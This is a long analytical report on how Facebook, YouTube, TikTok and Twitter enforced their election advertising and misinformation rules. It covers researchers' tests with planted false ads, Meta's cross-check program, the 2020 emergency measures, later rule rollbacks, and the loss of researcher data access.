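Matias and colleagues measured wrongful blocking directly, using ads that weren't about the 2018 election but that a careless reviewer might mistake for election ads. Some advertised music albums by artists who shared a surname with a candidate. The team got this idea from reports that Facebook had made the company behind Bush's Beans seek authorization. Other ads promoted national parks or Veterans Day parades. Facebook blocked ten of 238 ads and Google blocked none of 239. Facebook reversed both blocks that the team appealed.

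Google's perfect score could mean that Google judged the ads well, that it wasn't enforcing its rule, or that its rule was narrower. The narrower rule seems to be at least part of the explanation, since it didn't cover social issues.

The researchers chose ads that were likely to cause mistakes, so Facebook's 4.2% isn't the false-positive rate for ordinary ads either. The much higher rate for government websites comes from only 40 ads, seven of which were blocked, so the true rate for such ads could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 32%. The finding on bias also comes from a small sample. Seven of the ten blocked ads could have passed for left-leaning and three for right-leaning, and the researchers warn that a larger study might have found a difference.

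### Planting false ads

Matias's team didn't test whether the platforms let through ads they should have blocked, because that would have meant placing campaign ads, which US law forbids universities like theirs from doing. Global Witness, a nonprofit that investigates technology companies, tested this by submitting ads containing blatant falsehoods about elections, then withdrawing them after the platform made its decision but before they could run.

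Global Witness's first test of this kind in Brazil, in August 2022, used ten ads in Portuguese. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2022) records that the account was outside Brazil and hadn't gone through Facebook's identity check. Facebook accepted all ten ads. In October 2022, Global Witness and Cybersecurity for Democracy, Edelson's research group at New York University, submitted ten English and ten Spanish ads about the US midterms to each of three platforms. Some gave the wrong election date, and others told people to vote twice or said that only vaccinated people could vote in person. Test ads for the 2024 US election included false claims that people could vote online, according to Inquirer's *TikTok, FB approve ads with US elections disinfo, study says*, and that voters had to pass an English test, according to Oremus (2024).

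The table shows how many ads passed each platform's review in the tests where the number submitted is known. Amnesty International ran the 2026 test.

| Test | Ads per platform | Facebook | YouTube | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, August 2022 | 10 | 10 | not tested | not tested |
| US, October 2022 | 20 | 5, then 7 on a retest | 0 | 18 |
| US, 2022, death threats against election workers | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
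| Ireland, 2024 | 16 | not tested | 2 | 16 |
| UK, 2024 | 4 | not tested | 0 | 0 |
| US, September 2024 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Brazil, 2026 | 15 | 8 | not tested | not tested |

The companies mostly answered that the tests were too small or ended before ad review was complete. After the October 2022 test, Meta told Cybersecurity for Democracy that the reports used "a very small sample of ads" and that it reviews ads both before and after they go live. TikTok said that it prohibits election misinformation and paid political ads, and that it values outside feedback. Google didn't reply. In 2024 TikTok admitted that it had "incorrectly approved" four ads in the first stage of moderation, but told Fortune (2024) that they never ran.

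Meta is right that the tests were small. If the planted ads were a random sample of all such ads, YouTube's true miss rate could still be as high as 17% even though it stopped all 20. Stopping all four ads in the UK would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 60%. In 2022, TikTok approved 18 of 20 ads and YouTube approved none, a gap far too large to be chance. In 2024, TikTok approved four of eight and Facebook approved one of eight. That gap could be chance, since two equally accurate platforms would show one at least as large more than a quarter of the time.

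The samples also aren't random, and submitting more ads wouldn't fix that. Global Witness wrote the ads to be obviously false and submitted them from new or unverified accounts. Real advertisers might tell subtler lies, which are harder to catch, or use established accounts, which a platform may trust more. Planted ads also can't show how many false ads real advertisers submit. Facebook's approval of all ten test ads in Brazil proves that a false ad could get through its first review there, but not how many false ads Brazilians saw.

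The tests give some support to the point about later checks. In 2022, YouTube rejected only half of the US ads within a day and needed a few more days to reject the rest, so a tester who stopped after one day would have reported a 50% failure rate. But the argument is hard to verify, because responsible testers withdraw their ads before any later check can fail. Evidence about TikTok has to come from ads that did run. Oremus reported that NBC News had found 52 political ads on the platform despite its ban on them.

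A platform may reject a false ad without recognizing that it's false. In Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026), Facebook held back seven of the 15 ads because they looked political and the advertiser hadn't verified its identity, not because they were false. Whether Facebook would have run them for a verified advertiser is unknown.

### Was enforcement weaker outside the United States?

YouTube enforced its election rules unevenly across countries. In simultaneous tests in October 2022, it stopped every false test ad about the US midterms but approved every ad in a similar set about Brazil's election. It also approved all the false ads that Global Witness and Access Now, a digital rights group, submitted before India's 2024 election. Global Witness (2024) reviewed its results that year and said it had found more enforcement in Europe and the United States than in Africa, Asia and South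 America.

The Facebook audit appears to show the same pattern on a much larger scale. Among clearly political pages, Facebook missed 0.96% of political ads in the United States and 4.5% worldwide. Cybersecurity for Democracy lists the highest miss rates in Malaysia (45%), North Macedonia (37%) and Argentina (34%).

However, these percentages are shares of all political ads, so they partly reflect how many advertisers declared their ads. The audit's counts imply that US political pages left about 1% of their ads undeclared, compared with nearly 8% for pages elsewhere. Once an undeclared ad was running, Facebook was no better at catching it in the United States, where it caught 3.7%, than in the rest of the world, where it caught about 5%. A stricter first review may have taught American advertisers to declare their ads, in which case the gap in undeclared ads would still reflect enforcement.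 But Facebook doesn't publish the ads it rejects, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened. Le Pochat and colleagues also caution that differences between countries may have several causes, including whether an election was under way.

The data give less support to the idea that language is the main problem. In The Brussels Times, the researchers suggested that Facebook performs best in the United States and New Zealand because it has optimized its system for English. That fits those two countries, but Facebook's reviews of American ads in 2022 showed no clear difference between English and Spanish. It approved two of ten Spanish ads and three of ten English ads in the first test, then five Spanish and two English ads in the second, for totals of seven of 20 in Spanish and five of 20 in English. YouTube stopped all the Spanish ads, while TikTok approved nine of ten in each language and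 later missed every ad in Ireland, a mostly English-speaking country.

How much a company invests in a country may explain more. Edelson argued in Michigan Public that a platform needs to know a country's politics to recognize its political ads, and that Facebook had not invested in that knowledge everywhere. She also said that wrongful removals were far less common abroad than in the United States. That is hard to reconcile with her team's paper, which applied the American error rate to the whole world and suggested that the true global rate was probably higher. If she is right, the estimate of 40,191 wrongful removals is too high, as is the 83% figure that depends on it. Advertisers abroad would then have lost fewer legitimate ads, although users there would have seen more undeclared political ones.

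### Different decisions on the same ad

Two days after the first US test in October 2022, the testers submitted the same ads to Facebook again. This time it approved five Spanish ads, up from two, and two English ads, down from three. It approved a false election date both times in English but not in Spanish. The testers used a different account for the retest and posted from the United States instead of the United Kingdom, so Facebook may have been responding to the advertiser as well as the ad. Considering the advertiser would be a reasonable way to detect foreign interference, but not to decide whether an election date is correct.

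The ads for national parks are better evidence of inconsistency. All 40 used the same template, which urged people to visit a named park "before it's destroyed by climate change". Facebook blocked seven and published 33. Matias and colleagues considered the ads permissible, which would make the seven blocks mistakes. Someone who disagrees, because climate change is a political issue, would have to count the 33 approvals as mistakes instead. Facebook can't have been right about both groups unless the name of the park made the difference.

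Facebook also overlooked matches with its own records. In Brazil, 34 of the 835 undeclared ads in *Facebook Ads Monitor* had the same text as an ad already listed as political in Facebook's archive. The advertisers were inconsistent, but Facebook could have found the copies by comparing text.

### Did accuracy improve?

Facebook's enforcement did improve, at least in the United States. An earlier study by Edelson and two coauthors, which Le Pochat and colleagues use for comparison, covered May 2018 to June 2019. It found that 9.7% of political ads had run undeclared before Facebook detected them, and that 79% of the detections it sampled were wrong. By 2020–21 the figures had fallen to 1.7% and 55%. Undeclared ads probably fell largely because advertisers learned the rules, but the drop in wrong detections suggests that Facebook's decisions improved. Newsday (2024) reported that when Global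 Witness returned to the US in 2024, it found that the companies, "especially Facebook", had improved their moderation since 2022.

Publicity seems to have improved Facebook's enforcement. After Global Witness told Facebook about the ten Brazilian ads in 2022, Facebook approved between 20% and 50% of the ads in further tests, down from 100%. Meta told Coda Story (2022) that it had "prepared extensively" for the election, and announced that it would prohibit ads questioning the election's legitimacy. But Global Witness (2022) replied that Meta already had that rule and needed to enforce it. Four years later, Facebook still accepted eight of Amnesty International's 15 ads.

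## Why did platforms make exceptions to their rules and later withdraw them?

Rule-breaking posts sometimes stay online because a platform misses them, and sometimes because it has chosen to treat the person who posted them differently. Facebook openly made such exceptions for politicians. It also made them for a much larger group of prominent users, with little public explanation.

The exception Facebook made openly was its newsworthiness allowance, which let it leave up a post that broke its rules if the public interest in seeing the post outweighed the risk of harm. In September 2019, when Facebook confirmed that fact-checkers wouldn't review politicians' statements, it added that it would generally treat politicians' posts as newsworthy, except for ads and posts that could put people in danger. Facebook reasoned that voters should see what politicians say, even when it is offensive. But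 this gave politicians, who already reached a larger audience than most users, more freedom to break the rules. In June 2021, Facebook dropped the presumption that their posts were newsworthy.

The other exception was a program called cross-check. Facebook usually removed an ordinary user's post as soon as it identified the post as breaking a rule. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up until more people had reviewed it, and these reviewers could apply exceptions that reviewers of ordinary posts usually couldn't. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that the lists included millions of accounts, according to documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager.

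Meta, Facebook's parent company, had a reasonable case for extra review. It said in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that it had built cross-check to prevent over-enforcement. It was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million daily mistakes. Wrongly deleting a candidate's post also affects more people than wrongly deleting a private user's.

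The Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, examined the cross-check program and concluded in December 2022 that Meta had chosen many of the protected users for business reasons. Meta had clear criteria for listing business partners and government leaders, but journalists and civil society groups had no clear way to get on the lists. A decision on a listed user's post could take more than five days on average. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, so the Board could not tell whether the program was preventing mistakes or just delaying removals.

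In an election, a five-day delay can defeat the purpose of a rule. The Board made 32 recommendations but didn't ask Meta to abolish cross-check. The recommendations included hiding severe violations during the extra review, publishing the criteria for the lists, and publicly marking the accounts of listed candidates and business partners.

Meta's own staff had raised the problem years earlier. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a 2019 internal review in which they called the favoritism "not publicly defensible" and admitted, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." Audits like Global Witness's could not have detected the favoritism, because testers who submit false ads from new accounts will never be on a list of protected users.

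### Emergency measures in 2020

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook prepared temporary restrictions that employees called "break the glass" measures, for use if ordinary enforcement couldn't keep up. *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021) describes two actions among these measures. Facebook limited the spread of live videos that its software judged to be about the election, and it automatically removed suspected violations at a lower level of confidence than usual. Removing posts at lower confidence causes more wrongful removals, which is a good reason not to make such a measure permanent.

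After the vote, Facebook relaxed many of these restrictions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the company rolled back as many as 22 of them at some point, according to an internal spreadsheet. Haugen said it did so "as soon as the election was over", to put growth ahead of safety. Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, said it turned some off "responsibly and gradually" as warning signs such as spikes in user reports subsided, and left many in place until the inauguration. Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response* lists some that Facebook had withdrawn by January 6, including a freeze on comments on some group posts and a block on changing group names to ones that cast doubt on the result.

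*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (2024) provides the best evidence on what the measures achieved. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues worked with Meta to track about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. They counted the views of posts that fact-checkers had rated false and users had reshared at least 100 times. Those views fell from about 50 million a day in July to almost none just before Election Day, when one would normally expect them to rise. They jumped the day after the vote, declined again in late November and rose in December.

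The researchers judged that Facebook enforced its rules most strictly between October 9 and December 10 and again in January, so the December rise came as Facebook relaxed the measures. Their simplest explanation is that the measures worked and that withdrawing them let false posts spread again. They can't establish this, because they had no data on how many false claims people were trying to share. In December 2020, the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit by Texas over the results in four states and the Electoral College voted, so there may have been more false claims to share.

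These dates put the main relaxation five weeks after the vote, which fits Rosen's account of how quickly it happened better than Haugen's. However, the researchers relied on leaks and press reports for parts of the timeline, because Meta didn't give them the further details they requested. In Northeastern University's *Misinformation spread differently than most content on Facebook during the 2020 election*, Lazer said enforcement was already waning in mid-to-late November. The view counts also leave out most of what politicians said, because politicians were exempt from fact-checking. González-Bailón (2024) notes in a supplement that the study's lead academics never received the list of exempt pages.

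### Why Facebook missed "Stop the Steal"

Even if Facebook had kept every emergency measure, it would have struggled with the Stop the Steal movement, which spread the false claim that fraud had cost Trump the election. Members of an internal task force explained why in a review that BuzzFeed News published in full in April 2021. Facebook shut down the first Stop the Steal group, which appeared on election night, because its comments contained a lot of hate and incitement. Other groups quickly replaced it. Facebook judged each group separately, and most of the groups' posts broke no rule on their own.

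The task force called this enforcement "piecemeal". When it studied the groups as a network, it found that 67% of people who joined came through invitations, and that 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. Many of these heavy inviters interacted with each other. Facebook limited how many people a user could invite, but the groups still grew substantially.

Facebook's rules were part of the problem. After 2016, the company had concentrated on fake accounts and covert foreign operations, but most administrators of these groups were real people using their own accounts. The task force wrote that the company had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm". A miss rate doesn't measure this kind of failure, because posts that break no rule don't count as misses.

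The task force was also fairly sympathetic to the people who had made the decisions. It wrote that staff at the time found it hard to distinguish a campaign against the election from "protected free expression by users who were afraid and confused". Michigan Public (2021) described relief inside Facebook that election night had passed without unrest or major foreign interference, the scenarios it had feared most. The company learned from the episode and acted faster against a successor movement, Patriot Party, which never grew as large. Facebook said the review was not meant as a final document for the whole company.

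Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the Capitol attack on Facebook's handling of one set of measures, and held the rioters and those who incited them responsible. None of this evidence measures what caused the riot, so it can't contradict him on that point, but it does suggest that Facebook relaxed restrictions while the threat they addressed was still growing.

After the attack, Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump, who until then had benefited from their exceptions for politicians. Twitter cited "the risk of further incitement of violence". Facebook at first suspended him indefinitely. In May 2021, the Oversight Board upheld the decision to suspend him but objected that the rules provided for no indefinite penalty, and Facebook then set a term of two years. The company had not been "fully forthcoming" with the Board about cross-check, which Engadget describes as a central issue in the case.

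Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a University of Pittsburgh timeline of policy changes, shows how the suspensions ended. Twitter restored Trump's account in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Meta restored his accounts two months later and lifted its remaining restrictions in July 2024, saying that voters should be able to hear from both presidential nominees on the same basis.

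### How the platforms withdrew their rules

A platform can withdraw a rule by changing its text. It can also keep the text but stop enforcing it or cut enforcement staff. Outsiders can see a change in the text by comparing two versions of the policy, but they usually learn about the other kinds of rollback only if someone tells them.

| Date | What changed | Kind of rollback | How the public learned of it |
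|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Twitter stopped acting on false claims about the 2020 election | Enforcement stopped | Twitter told a CNN reporter in January 2022 |
| Summer 2022 | Meta decided to accept ads calling the 2020 election stolen | Text changed | Meta updated a policy page; The Wall Street Journal drew attention to it in November 2023 |
| November 2022 | Twitter cut 15% of its trust and safety staff days before the midterms | Staff cut | A Twitter executive gave the figure after the layoffs |
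| January 2023 | Twitter began to lift its 2019 ban on political ads | Text changed | Twitter announced it |
| June 2023 | YouTube stopped removing false claims of fraud in past presidential elections | Text changed | YouTube announced it |
| September 2023 | X cut half of its election integrity team | Staff cut | Reporters revealed it and Musk confirmed it |
| January 2025 | Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States | Program ended | Meta announced it |
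| September 2025 | YouTube offered a way back to creators it had banned under withdrawn election and COVID-19 rules | Penalties reversed | Google told a congressional committee |

The companies announced most changes to the text of their rules, but reporters or Congress often had to uncover the rest. According to Pitt Cyber, a Senate committee reported in June 2023 that Meta had laid off 80% of its election staff. Layoffs had also left YouTube with only one person leading misinformation policy worldwide, according to a Senate letter that Pitt Cyber cites.

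Anyone who only read Twitter's policies would have missed its first rollback. In January 2021, Twitter introduced a rule against false claims about election results, with escalating penalties for repeat offenders. Two months later, it stopped applying the rule to claims about 2020. The New York Times reported in June that Twitter had "loosened" enforcement, but according to Dale's *Twitter says it has quit taking action against lies*, the company did not disclose that it had stopped altogether until CNN asked. A spokesperson said that Twitter had designed the policy for use during an election, and that President Biden had been in office for more than a year. That is a sensible reason for a time limit, but the policy didn't include one. Jesse Lehrich of the campaign group Accountable Tech, who had praised the new rule, was furious that Twitter had dropped it "and told nobody".

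Meta's change on ads was technically public. The company pointed out that it had announced its approach to the 2022 midterms in a blog post that August. The post said that Meta would reject ads questioning the legitimacy of "the upcoming election", which left readers to infer that ads about past elections were now acceptable. Meta also updated its policy page, but Denver7 reported that the change went widely unnoticed for more than a year. The date is also unclear. Pitt Cyber lists the change under November 2022, while *Meta ad policy allowing 2020 election denial followed warning of political backlash* (Zahn, 2023) cites former employees who put the decision in the summer.

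The rollbacks mostly concerned claims about past elections. YouTube kept its rules against misleading people about when, where or how to vote, and Google again paused election ads after the polls closed in 2024. Meta and Google also began requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated content in political ads. *How Meta, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube plan to address 2024 election misinformation* (Wenn, 2023), published in July by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that most of the written policies hadn't changed since the 2022 midterms, although enforcement was inconsistent.

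The advocacy group Free Press (2023) gave a much bleaker picture that December. It counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had removed over about a year, and more than 40,000 layoffs. The two accounts differ partly because Wenn looked at election misinformation rules, whereas Free Press included rules on hate and COVID-19. Free Press also didn't subtract new rules from its count, and it counted minor and major rules equally. The layoffs covered employees and contractors of all kinds, though Free Press said that many had worked in trust and safety. These figures therefore show that the retreat was broad but don't measure how much election enforcement the companies lost.

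Platforms continued to roll back measures after that count. In August 2024, Meta stopped temporarily reducing the reach of suspected falsehoods while fact-checkers reviewed them. Rosen had cited this practice, among other measures, when defending Facebook three years earlier. Free Press (2024) judged that, with few exceptions, the platforms' problems with election integrity had worsened since its first report.

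### Which explanations fit the timing?

Observers at the time often gave several causes. NDTV linked the rollbacks in September 2023 to layoffs, cost cutting and pressure from right-wing groups. The dates make some of these causes more plausible than others, to a degree that varies by company.

Cost cutting explains the staff cuts well. Twitter, Meta and Google all laid off thousands of people between November 2022 and early 2023, most of whom didn't work on elections. Cost cutting explains Meta's decision on ads less well, because that decision came before the company's mass layoffs. A wish for more ad revenue doesn't explain it well either. According to Zahn, Meta spent months in 2022 preparing to ban political ads altogether, with the support of Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, who thought the ads caused trouble and brought in little money. X had a stronger financial motive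 to sell political ads again, since Musk said in July 2023 that its ad revenue had fallen by about half.

Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 explains much of what happened at the company afterward. But Twitter had stopped enforcing its rule on claims about the 2020 election 19 months earlier, and Meta changed its ad rule before the sale closed. Musk may still have influenced other companies indirectly. Axios' *Big Tech rolls back misinformation measures ahead of 2024* (2023) observed that his promise of free speech had made Twitter attractive to politicians who felt mistreated elsewhere. That could have encouraged YouTube to relax its own rule in June 2023, but no evidence shows that it did.

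Platforms faced political pressure both to restrict speech and to carry it. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, contrasts laws in New York and the European Union against hate speech and misinformation with laws in Texas and Florida meant to force platforms to carry certain political speech. The free-speech group FIRE points to leaks showing that government officials privately threatened platforms and made demands of them. Such pressure may help explain both why companies adopted strict rules and why they dropped them.

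Several platforms loosened their rules as Republicans gained power, as we would expect if companies simply follow whoever is in power. YouTube changed its rule five months after Republicans took control of the House of Representatives, whose Judiciary Committee had subpoenaed Google's parent company about content moderation. Meta ended US fact-checking less than two weeks before Trump's second inauguration. YouTube made its offer to banned creators in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee. Twitter's decision in March 2021 doesn't fit this pattern, because Democrats then controlled the White House and both houses of Congress and mostly wanted platforms to do more about false election claims. Twitter's own explanation, that the election was over, fits that date better.

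The companies also expressed doubts about whether the rules worked. YouTube's *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* said that removing false claims about 2020 "does curb some misinformation", but that it might also restrict political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm". YouTube had removed tens of thousands of videos under the rule, but it gave no data on violence to support this. The Facebook study suggests that strict measures can sharply reduce the spread of false posts, but it covers a package of emergency measures on a different platform, and it didn't measure violence either. YouTube's doubt may have been sincere, but outsiders had no way to check it.

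Some evidence suggests that Meta's leaders were sincerely concerned about speech. In 2019, Zuckerberg argued that companies shouldn't judge politicians' words, while critics were attacking him for that position. Clegg took a similar view in 2022. He believed that ads calling an upcoming election rigged could do immediate harm by discouraging people from voting, but that democratic institutions should settle disputes about past elections. Employees objected that false claims about the 2020 election had already helped cause violence and could damage trust in later elections. Yael Eisenstat, who had worked on election integrity at Facebook, said she didn't understand the logic of choosing which elections people could lie about.

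But concern for speech can't by itself explain the timing if the executives had held the same view all along. Facebook tightened its rules in 2020 and later loosened them under the same chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Explaining the change in January 2025, he said that fact-checkers had been politically biased and that Meta's systems made too many mistakes, but he also described the recent election as a cultural turning point toward free speech.

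It is easier to tell whether a company acted on principle or under pressure when the two would lead to different decisions, and YouTube offers a partial test. In January 2022, while Democrats held power in Washington, it took down a campaign ad in which Billy Long, a Republican congressman running for the Senate, said that Democrats had rigged the 2020 election. The company said that its policies applied equally to everyone. Seventeen months later, with Republicans in control of the House, it allowed such claims. This sequence is consistent with pressure having mattered, but YouTube could also have changed its mind as the 2020 election receded.

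Accounts from former Meta employees don't settle the question either. Some told Zahn that lobbying staff had warned of Republican anger if the company banned ads denying the 2020 result, and some feared that such concerns had outweighed the merits. But the lobbying staff also warned of a backlash against the policy Meta chose, because their job was to describe the political risks of every option. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director who had left before the decision, said politics would "100%" have been part of it. She also said she would probably have made the same decision herself, because she was uneasy about a company choosing which political claims to allow.

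## How much could outsiders see of the platforms' enforcement?

Outsiders had four main ways to learn how platforms enforced their election rules. They could read the companies' transparency reports, search the ad archives, download posts in bulk through a data interface (API), or join a study run with the company. Testers who planted false ads needed none of these, but their tests were small.

Transparency reports covered the most enforcement, but they mainly counted what a company had removed. Such a count is hard to interpret without an estimate of what remained. Suppose users publish 2,000 false posts about voting in one month and a platform removes 1,000. The next month users publish 15,000 and the platform removes 3,000. Removals have tripled, but the share of false posts the platform missed has risen from 50% to 80%, and 12,000 remain instead of 1,000. A falling count could mean either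 that fewer people broke the rule or that the company had stopped looking.

Counting problematic posts without giving a denominator can also make a company look worse than it is. According to Persily and Tucker in *The Challenges and Opportunities for Social Media Research*, Twitter officials complained that journalists and scholars did this by not saying what share of users' feeds those posts made up.

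Takedown counts also treat large and small violations alike. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, studied 49 networks of deceptive accounts that Meta had removed, using viewing data that only Meta holds. The networks reached at least 37 million American Facebook users, but three of them accounted for more than 70% of the people reached. Each network counts as one takedown, even though removing one of those three mattered far more than removing most of the other 46.

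Meta's public takedown reports left out much of this activity. Meta announces when it removes a network that uses fake accounts to manipulate public debate, but often doesn't when it removes other deceptive networks, such as those that post about politics to make money. The 36 money-making networks in the study reached 27.7 million Facebook users, compared with 15.3 million for the 13 that tried to manipulate debate. These figures are minimums because, as Appel and colleagues caution, Meta may never have caught some networks and may not have kept the data on others.

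### What Facebook's ad archive left out

Facebook's archive was the most informative of the early ones. The researchers who audited it pointed out in NYU Tandon's *Researchers report widespread disclosure violations in political advertising on Facebook* that Google's archive excluded issue ads and Twitter's listed only a few hundred advertisers, while Facebook's covered 126,000 pages. Researchers could find more faults with Facebook partly because it published more.

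*A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* (Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy, 2020) audited 3.7 million American ads from May 2018 to June 2019. It found that 54.6% of the pages in the archive never named who had paid for their political ads, but these pages accounted for only 2.4% of spending. Other pages named a payer for some ads and not for others. In all, advertisers spent at least $37 million on ads with no named payer. The researchers also had no way to check whether the names advertisers gave were true.

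Facebook had promised to keep ads in the archive for seven years, but the team had copies of 7,817 ads that it could no longer retrieve from there. Facebook had changed its rules on which ads to include, for instance by exempting news publishers, and had applied the changes to old ads too. In other cases, the advertiser may have persuaded Facebook that its ad wasn't political. Some of the withdrawn ads came from candidates' campaigns and clearly belonged in the archive. The team noticed the withdrawals only because it had kept its own copies. After it told Facebook about gaps in the data, Facebook restored 46,210 ads that it had excluded unintentionally.

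One of the researchers reviewed 300 of the withdrawn ads and judged that 79% didn't meet Facebook's criteria for the archive, so Facebook was probably right to withdraw most of them. Le Pochat and colleagues compared this figure with their own later sample, in which they judged 55% of detections wrong. The fall from 79% to 55% doesn't establish that Facebook's detections improved, because the earlier sample contained only ads that Facebook had already withdrawn, where one would expect more mistakes.

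The ads that never entered the archive were a more serious obstacle to judging enforcement than the ones that disappeared from it. Facebook also didn't publish which advertisers it had banned, so when a page disappeared, Edelson and colleagues couldn't tell whether Facebook had removed it or its owner had deleted it.

The archive still helped the team find 23 pages, with names such as "Our Part Of Ohio" and "Union Patriots", that posed as separate communities and spent $163,539 on ads. The team found them by searching for nearly identical ads from pages that declared no connection. Facebook had the same data and more, so it could have run the same search.

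The archive was also unreliable around elections. Around the December 2019 UK election, a partial outage made 40% of ads inaccessible, and researchers had to discover the outage themselves. The *Facebook Political Advertising Transparency Report* from Illuminating, a project that studied ads in the 2020 US presidential race, also describes widespread bugs and limited data.

### A test of 11 companies' archives

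By 2024 many more companies had ad archives, because EU law required the largest platforms to keep one for ads of every kind. Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* (2024), a study with the research company CheckFirst, tested the archives of 11 companies in December 2023 and January 2024. The testers captured 100 ads at random on each platform and looked for them in its archive 24 hours later.

| Service | Share of sampled ads found | A limit on using the archive |
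|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 65% | Bulk access to political ads required identity verification |
| Instagram | 83% | Same archive and conditions as Facebook |
| Google Search | 67% | No search by keyword |
| YouTube | 100% | No search by keyword |
| TikTok | 83% | Researchers had to apply for bulk access |
| X | 100% | Only a downloadable file, with links in place of the ads' content |

X did best on completeness but was among the worst to use. Its file took five to ten minutes to load. Users could search only by advertiser, country and date, so someone looking for false claims about polling places would have had to guess which advertisers were making them. Only paying customers could use X's bulk interface during the test, but by March 2024 X listed it as available with a free account.

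The percentages don't measure how many political ads were missing, because the sample also included ads for things like shoes and holidays. Some ads may also have arrived late, since Google Search ads sometimes took two or three days to appear. Google could show the same ad in several versions, which made matching harder. Mozilla didn't check whether the information about advertisers was correct or whether platforms had identified all their political ads.

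Mozilla concluded that none of the archives was fully functional, but it found progress. By 2024, Google's and Facebook's archives both included advertisers' targeting criteria and data on how people responded to the ads, which neither had included in 2019.

### How researchers lost access

To find political ads missing from the archive, researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them, as the one in the Brazilian study did. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of the people who ran the project and cut off their access to the platform's data.

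Clark (2021) gave Facebook's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. The extension collected usernames, links to profiles and Facebook's explanations of why a user was seeing an ad, including information about people who hadn't installed it. Facebook had warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched the tool, and given them until November 30 to stop. Clark added that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator.

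Facebook had reason to be careful, because the settlement followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had gathered data on millions of people who had never installed it. But the regulator denied that its order was to blame. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, a letter to Zuckerberg later that week, Levine (2021) wrote that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research". By then Facebook had conceded that the order didn't require it to close the accounts. The day after Levine's letter, lawmakers wrote to ask why Facebook hadn't contacted the regulator first (U.S. Senate, 2021).

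Levine's letter settled the legal point but not whether the extension invaded anyone's privacy. Mozilla addressed that question in *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*, having reviewed the extension's code and the way it asked users for consent and found it safe enough to recommend. Clark didn't specify whether the people who hadn't consented were ordinary users or advertisers, who have a weaker claim to privacy when they pay to reach the public.

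Facebook had offered the researchers another source of data, which Clark called more comprehensive than their own. According to Meta's *Increasing Transparency Around US 2020 Elections Ads* (2021), approved researchers could see the locations, interests and other criteria that advertisers had chosen for social issue, electoral and political ads. This was valuable information that the public archive lacked. But it covered only ads that advertisers or Facebook had already identified as political, so researchers still needed the extension to find the ones Facebook had missed.

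The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts* came from lawyers who represented Edelson and McCoy. The researchers later tested Facebook in other ways, including with planted ads in 2022. But the dispute showed that Facebook could use its terms of service to stop a method of checking its enforcement, even one that relied on volunteers.

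Twitter's withdrawal affected far more people. Persily and Tucker explain that researchers had studied Twitter more than its political importance justified because its data were among the easiest to get. In February 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API. Musk said that scammers and people trying to manipulate opinion were abusing it to run bots, and that a fee with identity checks would stop them. Academics could previously download up to 10 million posts a month for free. A new $100 plan allowed 10,000, and larger plans cost thousands of dollars a month or more. A fee may deter someone who wants to run 100,000 bots, but Twitter could have kept access free for researchers whose identity it had already checked.

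Meta closed CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used it to see which public posts on Facebook and Instagram got the most likes, comments and shares. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, was better in some ways because it included the text of comments and view counts, which CrowdTangle didn't show. View counts matter because a post with many comments may still have reached fewer people than a post with few.

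But Meta limited the new library to researchers at universities and other nonprofit institutions, who had to apply through an archive at the University of Michigan. Most commercial newsrooms therefore lost access. This seriously hurt the study of enforcement, because journalists had often uncovered changes that companies hadn't announced.

Neither Twitter's API nor CrowdTangle gave outsiders a record of enforcement. Researchers could save posts and see later which ones had disappeared, but they often couldn't tell whether the company had removed a post or the user had deleted it. The tools did let them find rule-breaking posts that were still online. Without bulk data, researchers now have to look for such posts largely by hand.

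### Studies that depended on Meta

Only a platform can compare what users saw under different rules. For the 2020 election, Meta worked with 17 outside academics on studies of Facebook and Instagram. Some were experiments that changed the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stressed that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence" and received no pay from the company.

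That independence had practical limits. Meta employees ran the analyses on the raw user data, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook*, published by CITAP, a research center with a member on the project. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe and report on its work, told Times Higher Education that the academics could have had direct access by becoming temporary Meta employees. They refused in order to stay independent. Wagner considered the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

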